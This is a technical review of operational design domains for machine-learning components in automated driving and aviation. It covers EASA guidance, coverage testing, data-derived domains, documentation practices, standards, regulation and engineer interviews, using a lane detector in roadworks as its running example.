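Besides ranges, the agency's ODD also includes the distribution of the parameters, meaning how often their values occur. In the earlier case of a wet winter, the car stayed within an ODD that simply permitted heavy rain. If the ODD also states that heavy rain makes up 2% of driving, the winter as a whole violates it, although no single journey does. Someone would have to record driving conditions for weeks to detect this.

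Werner and colleagues add a column for the distribution to their component-level table, because any estimate of the model's performance depends on it. Another column lists the sensor that supplies each parameter, which helps engineers trace errors and see which parameters no sensor measures. For instance, a lane detector never receives the rain rate as a number, but its developers still have to list rain in the ODD and record it while they collect images, or they won't know whether the images cover it.

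The 2024 paper does not cover reinforcement learning, so it would not have applied to the collision-avoidance software that learned to bank left. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

### A flight envelope, worked through

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) follows one domain down through these levels. It starts with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must be able to fly. It gives speed as a Mach number, the true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound.

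The engineers assign the take-off part of the envelope to an ML component. Its ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But the developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model inside the component to altitudes at or above sea level. The rest of the component must at least stop inputs below sea level from reaching the model.

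Then the product enters service, and some operators fly cargo aircraft. These are heavier and often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, reaching perhaps Mach 0.5. Three domains now exist for what people might call the same component:

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, as operated with cargo aircraft | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
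| Model inside the component | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

The developers may have intended the component only for other aircraft, in which case the cargo operators are using it outside its ODD. Or the developers may have missed a requirement, and the ODD should have extended to Mach 0.5. The flight data look the same in both cases, so only a record of the developers' intent can show which is true. If the model gives the right answer at Mach 0.45, its output is correct but outside the ODD.

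Kaakai and colleagues also classify individual data points. A point is *nominal* when it lies in the interior of the domain. It is an *edge case* when one parameter is at its limit and a *corner case* when it lies where limits meet. An *outlier* lies outside. The label depends on whose domain the point is compared with:

| Data point | For the model | For the component as specified |
|---|---|---|
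| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier |

Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is within both the speed and altitude ranges, but it is an outlier because no runway is that high. The two ranges alone would describe a rectangle. Kaakai and colleagues exclude this corner of it, much as the stopping distance excludes part of the lane detector's table.

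A data error can also put a point in the wrong place. If a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, the input looks nominal, but the model responds for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues call such a point an *inlier* and suggest comparing inputs from independent sources to find it.

### Novelty

A simple comparison would reveal that a cargo aircraft at Mach 0.45 breaks a written limit. *Novelty* is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues define it as data that satisfy the written ODD but would have fallen outside it if the ODD had included at least one more parameter. EASA defines it almost identically and attributes novelty in general to a poorly characterised ODD.

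In the flight-envelope example, the missing parameter is air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft in warm air has a lower Mach number at the same airspeed. The developers collected their data in one environment and assumed that the environment would not change. On a hot day, a take-off that should count as Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet gets the response suited to Mach 0.225. Both values are within the limits, so a check against the ODD passes.

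A drop from Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225 at constant airspeed is much larger than warm air would realistically cause. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature, so a drop that large would require air at about 190°C. Air 30°C warmer than the standard for that altitude would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what the model controls.

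The roadworks are a more realistic case. The car is on a dry motorway with visible white lines, good visibility and a permitted speed. It satisfies every row of the table above, so it is still inside the ODD as written. The hazard comes from the yellow lines, for which the table has no row.

Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring during operation may not detect novelty, because if developers could detect the relevant feature, they would already have made it a parameter. This argument is slightly overstated, since a car may well carry a map or a sign detector that could reveal roadworks, even though nobody has thought of using it for this purpose. They accept that an output outside the expected range can reveal novelty, but a white line reported at 50 cm would fall within that range. They therefore put most of the effort into finding the parameters during development and studying data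 from service so that developers can correct the ODD later.

Conversely, developers may reject good data as outliers because the ODD lacks a parameter that would have shown that the data belonged there.

### Deriving the domain from data

Operational records may contain relations between parameters that experts would struggle to write down. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* builds an ODD from such records without anyone specifying its shape. Each recorded state known to belong to the ODD becomes an *anchor*. A new state has an *affinity* between 0 and 1, which is high if the state is close to one or more anchors.

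With a single parameter *x*, the local affinity to an anchor at *x*ᵢ follows a bell curve:

αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The length scale σ determines how quickly the affinity falls with distance. The method then combines the local affinities of all *N* anchors:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs. Two moderate affinities therefore combine into a higher one, and the total never exceeds 1.

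Suppose a car has recorded rain rates of 0 and 4 mm per hour, which serve as anchors, and the length scale σ is 2 mm per hour. A rate of 2 mm per hour is one length scale from each anchor, so each local affinity is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The combined affinity is 1 − (1 − 0.61)², or 0.85.

| Rain rate | Affinity to the anchor at 0 | Affinity to the anchor at 4 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/h | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
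| 6 mm/h | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 mm/h | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter as much as the data. At a threshold of 0.5, the ODD would extend to about 6.4 mm per hour, although the car never recorded more than 4. At 0.99, it would shrink to two small, separate ranges, each extending about 0.3 mm per hour from its anchor, and would exclude a rate of 2 mm per hour.

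The method sets both σ and the threshold by rule. It calculates σ from the distances between neighbouring anchors, so that isolated anchors get narrower curves, and for these two anchors the rule gives 2.02. For the threshold, developers hold back some of the records and decide what share of valid states they are willing to exclude. If they accept 10%, they set the threshold so that about 10% of the held-back records fall below it. Developers can also supply states they know are outside the ODD, and the method narrows the nearby curves until the affinity at each of those states is low enough.

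The aviation test used two parts of a collision-avoidance system under development, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The ODD of each was already known, so the test could show how well the method recovered it. The vertical part had 622,110 anchors and the horizontal part had 385,925. For each part, the researchers generated a million further states, half spread over ranges slightly wider than permitted and half close to anchors.

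At every threshold, more than 99% of the states that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. Accepting every state would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, the method identified only 59% of the valid vertical states and 46% of the valid horizontal ones, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

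Another test removed a region from the vertical data and checked whether the method would wrongly include it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents around the remaining data, included 55% of the test points from the missing region. The new method included 4%, or 0.6% when given the region's points as forbidden states.

For these results, the same processes generated the data for building and for testing, and nobody has evaluated the method under dataset shift or with mislabelled records. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In a sparse synthetic example with five parameters, one setting gave a region that overlapped the true ODD by 59% at a fixed threshold, while the default gave at most 3%.

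More fundamentally, the method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If drivers often used lane keeping in roadworks and nobody labelled those records as forbidden, the method would include roadworks in the ODD. It also doesn't find missing parameters. If the records have no column for temporary markings, a motorway with yellow lines and one without them are the same data point, however many journeys the car has recorded. The paper presents the method as a supplement to expert knowledge and one piece of evidence in a larger safety case.

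### Covering the domain with tests

Whoever draws the boundary, developers still have to test what lies inside it. EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD but doesn't specify how to demonstrate this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose to divide each parameter into bins and count the combinations that at least one test has reached:

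coverage = combinations reached / combinations required

Only a coverage of 1 is sufficient, which is difficult to achieve because of the number of combinations. The vertical collision-avoidance system used as the case study has just five variables: the altitude difference between two aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice to the pilot (9 bins). Together, these give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

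Stefani and colleagues first assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they ignore the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. This leaves 192,000 combinations of the remaining variables. They then remove those that can't lead to a near collision, which here means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. An aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 53 feet per second, so with 10 seconds left, a gap of more than about 633 feet can't shrink to that in time. They also remove cases in which the aircraft are moving apart, which leaves 76,416 combinations.

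The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that matter (2.62%). The earlier researchers hadn't designed their simulations for coverage, so low figures were to be expected, but few people would guess from the size of the dataset that more than 97% of the relevant combinations were untested. The method also lists the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new test scenarios.

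Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is true only if the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft can change altitude at 3,200 feet per minute, their formula gives a limit of about 1,170 feet at 10 seconds. A gap of 1,000 feet, which the case study discards, could then close within those 10 seconds. The level-flight assumption is itself an operating condition, and it removes far more combinations than the physical limits do.

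Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Even full coverage would not show that the system works. A test in a bin shows only that someone tried those conditions, and the model may have given the wrong answer. A neural network may also treat two inputs from the same bin very differently. Coverage includes only the parameters that people chose, so if nobody listed line color, a lane detector could reach a coverage of 1 without being tested on a yellow line.

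### Is a human description the right one?

Written domains may have a more basic problem than missing rows. People describe conditions in words like "rain" and "motorway", while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. In the 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the domain in which a model really works is fundamentally different from the one people write down for it, and that engineers who rely too heavily on the written one will miss safety problems and gain false confidence.

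Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted this from a table of weather and road types. They also warn against assuming that the conditions that make driving difficult for people, such as fog and rain, are the ones that make it difficult for a model. They think that adding detail to the written domain and more training data will close a few gaps at best, perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

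They would rather put the effort into testing the trained model. Engineers would still use a written domain to design the model, but would then test it to find out where it works, compare the results with the written domain, and look for a way to manage each gap elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the model only when a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy.

Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone has to translate the model's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use, such as places and weather. Retraining may also move the boundary, and then the safety analysis has to change with it. They want to find something close to the model scope, which nobody can determine in full, but engineers could map parts of it, and a partial map would be useful.

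The claim that a written domain gives false confidence is plausible, but the paper has no experiment to support it, and the collision-avoidance study is evidence against it. Stefani and colleagues wrote the domain down, counted how much of it their data covered, and found that nearly two million rows covered very little. A written domain is more likely to mislead people who never check their data against it.

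Some tasks also require a written domain. Developers need one before training, when there is no model to examine, to decide which data to collect. Operators and regulators need limits they can read, which is why Werner and colleagues chose a table. A driver, for example, can follow the instruction "do not use in roadworks" but not a boundary defined in the space of possible images.

Probing the model would not reveal the hazard in the roadworks either. Engineers who probed the lane detector with images of yellow and white lines together might find that it locates the white ones perfectly, and would record no gap. Ryan and McDermid's objection is strongest where a model makes errors that people wouldn't expect. Where the output is accurate but the context is wrong, the engineers have to know the context, and a written domain is the place to record it.

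### An ODD for general-purpose models

All of these methods assume that someone knows what the component is for. Developers often don't know this for general-purpose AI models, which can write, answer questions and produce code on almost any subject. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining an ODD for these models too. The paper first appeared in March 2023 and has been on arXiv since June 2026.

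Khlaaf starts from a point familiar from hazard analysis, that a system can cause harm while it meets its specification. Assessors therefore have to ask what harm could follow in a particular use, and most audits of AI models examine general properties without defining the use. For a general-purpose model, the number of possible applications then makes the risks intractable. Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories:

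| Category | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Law, human health, finance |
| Users or agents | The people involved, including those the data describe | End user, data labeller, human in the loop |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, sensor, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system may harm disproportionately | Age, disability, language |
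| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, computing power, money |

Assessors use the categories to find hazards, then rate each one by severity and likelihood. They must do this separately for each intended use, because the same fault can have different consequences in a law firm and in a hospital. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive and contrary to established safety practice to wait until someone can evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

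The proposal uses the term ODD more loosely than the ISO format, in which each row states a condition that the surroundings either satisfy or don't. Khlaaf's first two categories can work this way, since a company can permit a model for contract review by lawyers and exclude medical advice. The other three are mostly prompts for finding hazards, more like the guide words of a HAZOP than a table of permitted conditions. It isn't clear what it would mean for a system to be outside "disability" or "computing power".

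A product built on a general-purpose model can have an ODD in the stricter sense. For example, a bank that offers a chatbot for questions about its accounts can write down the permitted topics, languages and customers, and test the chatbot on them. But a customer can leave the ODD with one sentence, such as a question about how much of a medicine to take, and the model may well answer, perhaps correctly. No measurement like a Mach number shows that this has happened, so the bank needs some way to recognise the topic, which may require another ML component.

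It's doubtful that the underlying model can have an ODD when its developer offers it for any purpose. The developer could include every field of application, but the system would then have to work in every combination of the included conditions. Khlaaf lists 17 fields and nine roles for a human in the loop, which already make 153 combinations before languages or countries are considered. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm, which depends on how often people put the model to each use. The workable version of the proposal requires a separate assessment for each use, which places much of the work on the companies that deploy the model, many of which had no part in developing it.

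## Standards, audits and interviews: how deployment assumptions are recorded

A company that deploys someone else's model can assess its own use only if it knows what the developers assumed. Suppose the lane detector's developers know they trained and tested it only on roads with permanent markings. They and their colleagues can record this in at least five places, each with a different author and reader.

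| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | The team that collects and labels images | Model developers | "Motorway images, dry weather, white markings" |
| Model card | Model developers | Engineers who choose or integrate the component | "Tested on permanent white markings" |
| Component requirement | Requirements engineers | The developers or an outside supplier | "Shall locate permanent lane markings to within 10 cm" |
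| Safety case | Safety engineers | Assessors and regulators | "Context: motorways without roadworks" |
| Instructions for use | Technical writers and lawyers | Drivers | "Lane keeping may not work correctly in roadworks" |

The entries are invented, but the types of document are common. Gebru and colleagues proposed standard datasheets for datasets, with questions about how people collected the data and what they intended it for. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and its test results under different conditions.

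The assumption can get lost from one entry to the next even when all five are true. The dataset entry lists what the images contain, but few people think to list what is missing from them. A requirements engineer who reads "permanent white markings" on the model card may take it as a description of the task and not realise that the test roads had no other markings. The driver gets the vaguest version, "may not work correctly", which suggests that lane keeping will lose the lines and switch off. In the roadworks, it keeps following the white lines instead.

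### Assume-guarantee contracts

Software engineers have long used *assume-guarantee contracts* to combine parts made by different teams. A contract consists of an assumption *A* about the surroundings and a guarantee *G* about the component. The component satisfies the contract if *G* holds in every situation where *A* holds. For the lane detector, a contract might be:

- *A*: the road is a dry motorway with visible permanent markings, and visibility is at least 100 m.
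- *G*: in at least 99% of images, the detector places each permanent line within 10 cm of its true position.

When *A* is false, the supplier has no obligations under the contract, so the detector could report random positions in heavy rain and the supplier would still have met the contract.

Because an error rate depends on the mix of conditions, engineers also need to state that mix in *A*, or require *G* to hold for each condition separately. If the car spends a share *q* of its driving outside *A*, the contract limits the overall error rate only to

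overall error ≤ (1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 100%

With *q* at 2%, the limit is 0.98% + 2% = 2.98%, so two-thirds of the errors the contract allows could come from 2% of the driving.

Contracts are most useful where two components meet. The planner's contract assumes that the lines it receives mark the lane traffic must follow, but the detector's contract guarantees only that it locates the permanent lines. An engineer has to show that the detector's guarantee implies the planner's assumption, which requires another premise, that the permanent lines are the ones in force.

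That premise is false in the roadworks, even though the detector's assumption and guarantee may both hold there. "Permanent markings only" therefore has two meanings, which are easy to confuse when a model card gives only that one line. It can mean that nobody has measured the detector's accuracy among yellow lines, which the developers could fix with more tests. It can also mean that the planner must not rely on white lines when yellow ones are present, and more tests of the detector would not change this.

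Contracts also help when a supplier delivers a new version of a component. Engineers can substitute it without rechecking the rest of the system if it assumes no more than the old version and guarantees no less. A retrained detector that is now right in more images (99.5%) still fails this test if it works only in daylight and the old one also worked at night.

### Safety elements out of context

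A supplier often develops a component before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for preventing hazards from malfunctioning electronics, lets the supplier develop such a component as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier documents its assumptions about the safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the component and the surroundings the component will work in, and develops it to fit them.

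The carmaker that integrates the component must establish whether each assumption holds for its own vehicle. If one doesn't, its engineers analyse the effect. They can accept the difference if it doesn't endanger any safety goal. Otherwise they must change the vehicle's design or have the component changed.

This works well for an assumption like "the camera sits 1.2 to 1.5 m above the road", because an engineer can check the camera's position on a drawing and it stays the same for the life of the car. An engineer can't check "there are no temporary markings" this way, because it is true on one stretch of road and false on the next. The supplier can turn it into an assumption about the vehicle: "Another part of the vehicle stops lane keeping from using the detector's output where temporary markings are in force." A carmaker can accept this if its cars recognise roadworks, and otherwise will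 find a gap in its design before anyone drives the car.

ISO 26262 gives a supplier little reason to consider an assumption about lane markings, since accurately reporting a white line isn't a malfunction. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by performance limitations instead of faults. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) argues that ISO 26262 doesn't readily accommodate ML and that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit support for managing datasets, where assumptions about lane markings usually start.

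### A sample record

A useful record would include the assumption and everything people need to act on it. The example below uses invented details for the lane detector.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Where lane keeping is active, the permanent white markings are the ones in force |
| Reason | The planner treats the reported lines as the edges of the open lane |
| Evidence about performance | 12,000 test images, all from roads with permanent markings only; no results for roads with yellow lines as well |
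| Evidence about use | Roadworks are common on motorways, so drivers will regularly break this assumption |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for lane keeping at the carmaker |
| Check before release | Confirm that the car can recognise roadworks without relying on the lane detector |
| Runtime check | Road signs, cones or map data indicate roadworks ahead |
| Action on violation | Alert the driver, hand back control before the lanes divide, and log the place and time |
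| Remaining gap | Yellow lines with no sign, cone or map entry |
| Review | After any retraining, change of camera or launch in a new country |

The record separates two kinds of evidence that people easily confuse: how well the detector performs when the assumption holds, and how often the assumption holds. The test images provide only the first. The evidence on how often this assumption holds is discouraging.

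The assumption's owner is at the carmaker because only the carmaker can act when the assumption is violated. A supplier can document the assumption, but it doesn't control the planner or the warning to the driver.

The runtime check has to happen early enough for the action it triggers to work. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 m while a driver who needs five seconds takes over, so a camera that recognises yellow lines at 60 m would detect them too late. Cars would probably need map data or advance warning signs.

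### What regulators and standards bodies require

Aviation has the most detailed proposals. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets objectives for companies seeking approval for an ML system. Under objective CO-04, quoted by Werner and colleagues, applicants should document the concept of operations, with a focus on the operational domain and on "specific operational limitations and assumptions". Under DA-03, they define the parameters of the ML component's ODD and trace them to the corresponding operational domain parameters. Stefani and colleagues attribute EASA's demand for full coverage of the ODD to objectives such as DM-08 and LM-16.

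The direction of the trace in DA-03 affects whether it reveals conditions missing from the ODD. Suppose the lane detector's ODD has no row for temporary markings, but the operational domain includes roadworks. An engineer who traces each ODD row upwards will find a match for every row and miss the gap, which tracing down from the operational domain would reveal.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA took a step towards binding requirements on 10 November 2025, when it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school lists the operational domain among the notice's main subjects.

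AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. Comments on the first notice closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list affected parties ranging from aircraft designers and crews to airport operators and ground handlers, so many people may eventually have to read a statement of operating limits.

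EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions they can ask applicants before the rules are final, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for. EASA recommends settling such matters before discussing detailed routes to approval.

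For railways, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) sets out steps for the whole lifecycle of an ODD. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that all AI applications would benefit from similar requirements, and that the work needs system engineers as well as data scientists.

The EU AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use. For a high-risk system, the provider must state this purpose in the instructions for use, along with the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The training and test data must reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Organisations that deploy the system must follow the instructions.

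The provider must also describe risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so excluding a condition in the small print is not enough if people are likely to ignore the exclusion. For example, drivers would probably leave a lane-keeping system on through roadworks.

These duties don't yet apply, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. IntuitionLabs, a software company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft are also in Annex I, but in a part where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take the requirements into account when they write further rules for those industries, and NPA 2025-07 is an early result. A carmaker therefore can't assume that the lane detector's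 instructions will fall under the Act in August 2028.

Two voluntary standards address the matter more directly for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and covers the datasets used to develop them. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

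UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for an automated vehicle, including a defined operational design domain and an explanation of what happens when the vehicle leaves it. It also calls for companies to keep checking whether the claims in the safety case hold once the vehicle is in service. It sets no minimum performance level. It was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a lane-keeping feature that relies on an attentive driver falls outside its main scope.

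### Audits of published documents

In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The limitations and evaluation sections, where a reader would look for an assumption about lane markings, were among those they most often left empty.

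*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 93 of them reported no evaluation at more than one site. A hospital could not find out from these documents whether a device had worked in places like its own.

Both audits measure what developers disclose, which may be less than they know. A manufacturer may have tested at ten hospitals and told the regulator so in confidence, and a model on Hugging Face may be a student's experiment that nobody will deploy. A complete document can also mislead. If the lane detector's model card had a full page on limitations in rain and darkness, an auditor would count the section as filled in, even if it never mentioned roadworks. To find that omission, auditors would have to compare the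 document with the conditions of actual use, which is much more work than counting sections.

### Interviews with engineers

Interviews can reveal why an assumption was never written down. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people about how they define the operating context for automated driving. Seven worked for two suppliers that sell directly to carmakers, and four worked for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

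All 13 interviewees agreed with the J3016 definition of an ODD but felt the lack of a standard format for writing one. Ten wanted road and lane conditions stated explicitly, because automated driving depends so heavily on them. Their order of work also varied. One interviewee started from the intended use, explored where it would take place and derived the ODD from that. Another started from an initial ODD, chose uses that fitted it and then widened the ODD step by step.

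The interviewees also reported that people make assumptions about the context without labelling them as assumptions. A developer who reads "the road has white lane markings" then can't tell whether someone has verified this or only assumed it. The developer often has no direct contact with the person who wrote the requirement, so can't easily ask. Sometimes a team discovers only during development that the context has changed.

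A focus group of four interviewees confirmed these problems by majority vote. This is weak validation because the same people had raised the problems, and most of the interviews took place at one supplier.

Problems also arise when engineers choose training data. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people connected with car, telecommunications, camera and other technology companies and identified 17 challenges. Four interviewees described a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which teams often choose by poorly documented habits. Six said they had no clear requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another mentioned a requirement that images shall contain a road, without specifying what kind.

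One challenge Heyn and colleagues found is that the design domain can depend on what data a company already has. Under the standards, engineers should define the domain first and then collect data to match it. If a company has no images of roadworks, roadworks may drop out of the domain without anyone deciding that the product doesn't need to handle them.

Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. One interviewee said their team treated a neural network as a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us" the details. The procedure for safety elements out of context requires a carmaker to check its supplier's assumptions, which it can't properly do without those details. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, but suppliers may have little reason to agree.

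Secrecy and poor communication do more damage because so many companies are involved. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) draws on 14 interviews at six companies, including data-labelling firms, suppliers of safety software and a carmaker. One such company could give an instruction to trace only the permanent white lines, another could follow it, and a third could have problems as a result.

Even a well-written record goes out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use *requirements debt* for the backlog that builds up when written requirements are incomplete or outdated. One form is *semantic drift*, in which a team retrains a model or adds abilities but the document still describes the old behaviour. New cameras cause a similar problem if engineers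 update the sensor's specification but not the requirements that depend on its range or resolution. One interviewee said that safety tests once common to Europe now differ by country, so a company has to maintain several versions of its requirements.

The link between these changes and outdated documents is partly the researchers' interpretation. Many of the quotations are about new technology and don't mention records. For example, the evidence for delayed re-verification is a remark that computing will move "from binaries into quantum in the future". The paper also gives a total of 13 companies, but only 11 appear in its list of interviewees. Saeeda and Abraham's broader explanation, that models and data change faster than the processes for writing requirements, is still plausible.

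All three research teams worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, and much of their evidence comes from the Swedish car industry. Their findings agree closely but don't show how common undocumented assumptions are across the industry, and none of the teams traced an assumption from a document to an accident.

### Tracing images to the domain and back

If people forget to record assumptions, software might find some of them by comparing the dataset with the ODD. Rabe proposes to describe the ODD as a set of scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle's own motion, the motion of other road users and the environment. A *support function* then assigns to each scenario the images in the dataset that show it. With invented numbers, the result for a lane-detection dataset of 10,000 motorway images might look like this:

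| Scenario | Inside the ODD? | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight, permanent markings only | Yes | 9,400 |
| Dry, night, permanent markings only | Yes | 0 |
| Dry, daylight, yellow lines over white ones | No | 600 |

Tracing from the ODD to the data shows that the company permits night driving but has no images of it. Tracing in the other direction shows 600 images that the ODD excludes, and someone has to decide whether to change the images or the ODD. Rabe suggests three checks: whether every scenario has images, whether each has enough, and whether their distribution represents the ODD fairly.

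In the last step of Rabe's process, developers remove data that the ODD doesn't need and collect what is missing. Deleting the lane detector's 600 roadworks images altogether would be a mistake, because even if the developers don't want them for training, they could use them to test whether the car detects that it has entered roadworks.

Like the coverage count for collision avoidance, the trace misses any condition that nobody labelled, such as yellow lines.

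Rabe's work is a plan for a doctoral thesis. In the abstract, Rabe promises smaller datasets with the same performance, but the tests on public driving datasets that could show this are still planned. Rabe also surveyed existing development methods for ML and found that most research effort goes into training and verifying models, and much less into specifying the domain and managing data.

In aviation, Werner and colleagues make the ODD traceable through the order of development steps. Developers first define the concept of operations and the operational domain, then divide the system into functions, derive the ML component's ODD and finally choose its inputs. Each step produces a document that the next one uses, so an engineer who wonders why the ODD has a certain limit can trace it back to a scenario written for users.

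They tried the framework on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier ones for the same task. They don't claim the framework is enough for a complete assurance case, since it addresses only some of EASA's objectives. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the literature still lacks a full process for showing that data both span the ODD and follow its distribution.

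### The domain as part of the claim

People often state a test result first and mention its conditions afterwards, if at all. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the claim itself should include the domain. By that standard, "The detector places lines correctly in 99% of images" is incomplete and can't be checked until it specifies dry motorways with permanent white markings.

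Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract* for anyone who wants to use operating data to compare systems. Unlike an assume-guarantee contract, it places no condition on how a component behaves. It sets out what a measurement has to include before it can support a conclusion:

| Requirement | Question for the lane detector |
|---|---|
| Capability | Does the claim concern finding white lines or finding the open lane? |
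| Exposure | How many kilometres or images does the error rate refer to? |
| Domain | On which roads and in what weather did the cars drive? |
| Data capture | Which errors did the cars record, and who classified them? |
| Governance | Who had access to the data, and who chose the comparison? |

Asking the question about capability at the start would have exposed the ambiguity in the lane detector's requirement. A carmaker could report 99% accuracy in good faith while its customers took that to mean the car finds the open lane 99% of the time.

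Lin and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experiment, and they leave open how well the idea carries over from automated driving to other fields. Some of their advice takes little effort to follow, though. They want companies to decide before deployment what they will need to know later, because companies often can't recover information that the system never recorded. If a carmaker's logs have no field for temporary markings, its engineers may be unable to tell afterwards how often lane keeping was active in roadworks, however many kilometres the cars have driven.

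## Controlled tests: the same model in new weather, new places and with new sensors

A carmaker that has no records of lane keeping in rain can run a test in rain. Its engineers freeze the model, which means they stop changing its internal settings. They measure its accuracy in the original conditions, change one condition and measure again. Since the model is the same both times, any difference in the score comes from the test data, but it is hard to change only one thing about that data.

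Most of these tests use object detectors, which draw a box around each car or person and give each box a confidence score. Testers often compare a box with the correct one using *intersection over union* (IoU), the space the two boxes share divided by the total space they cover. A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7. *Average precision* (AP) combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Mean average precision* (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

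### Why matched scenes are stronger evidence

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K driving dataset. They then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. YOLO11m did best in clear weather, with 68 mAP. It scored 69 in fog, 52 in both rain and snow, and 32 at night.

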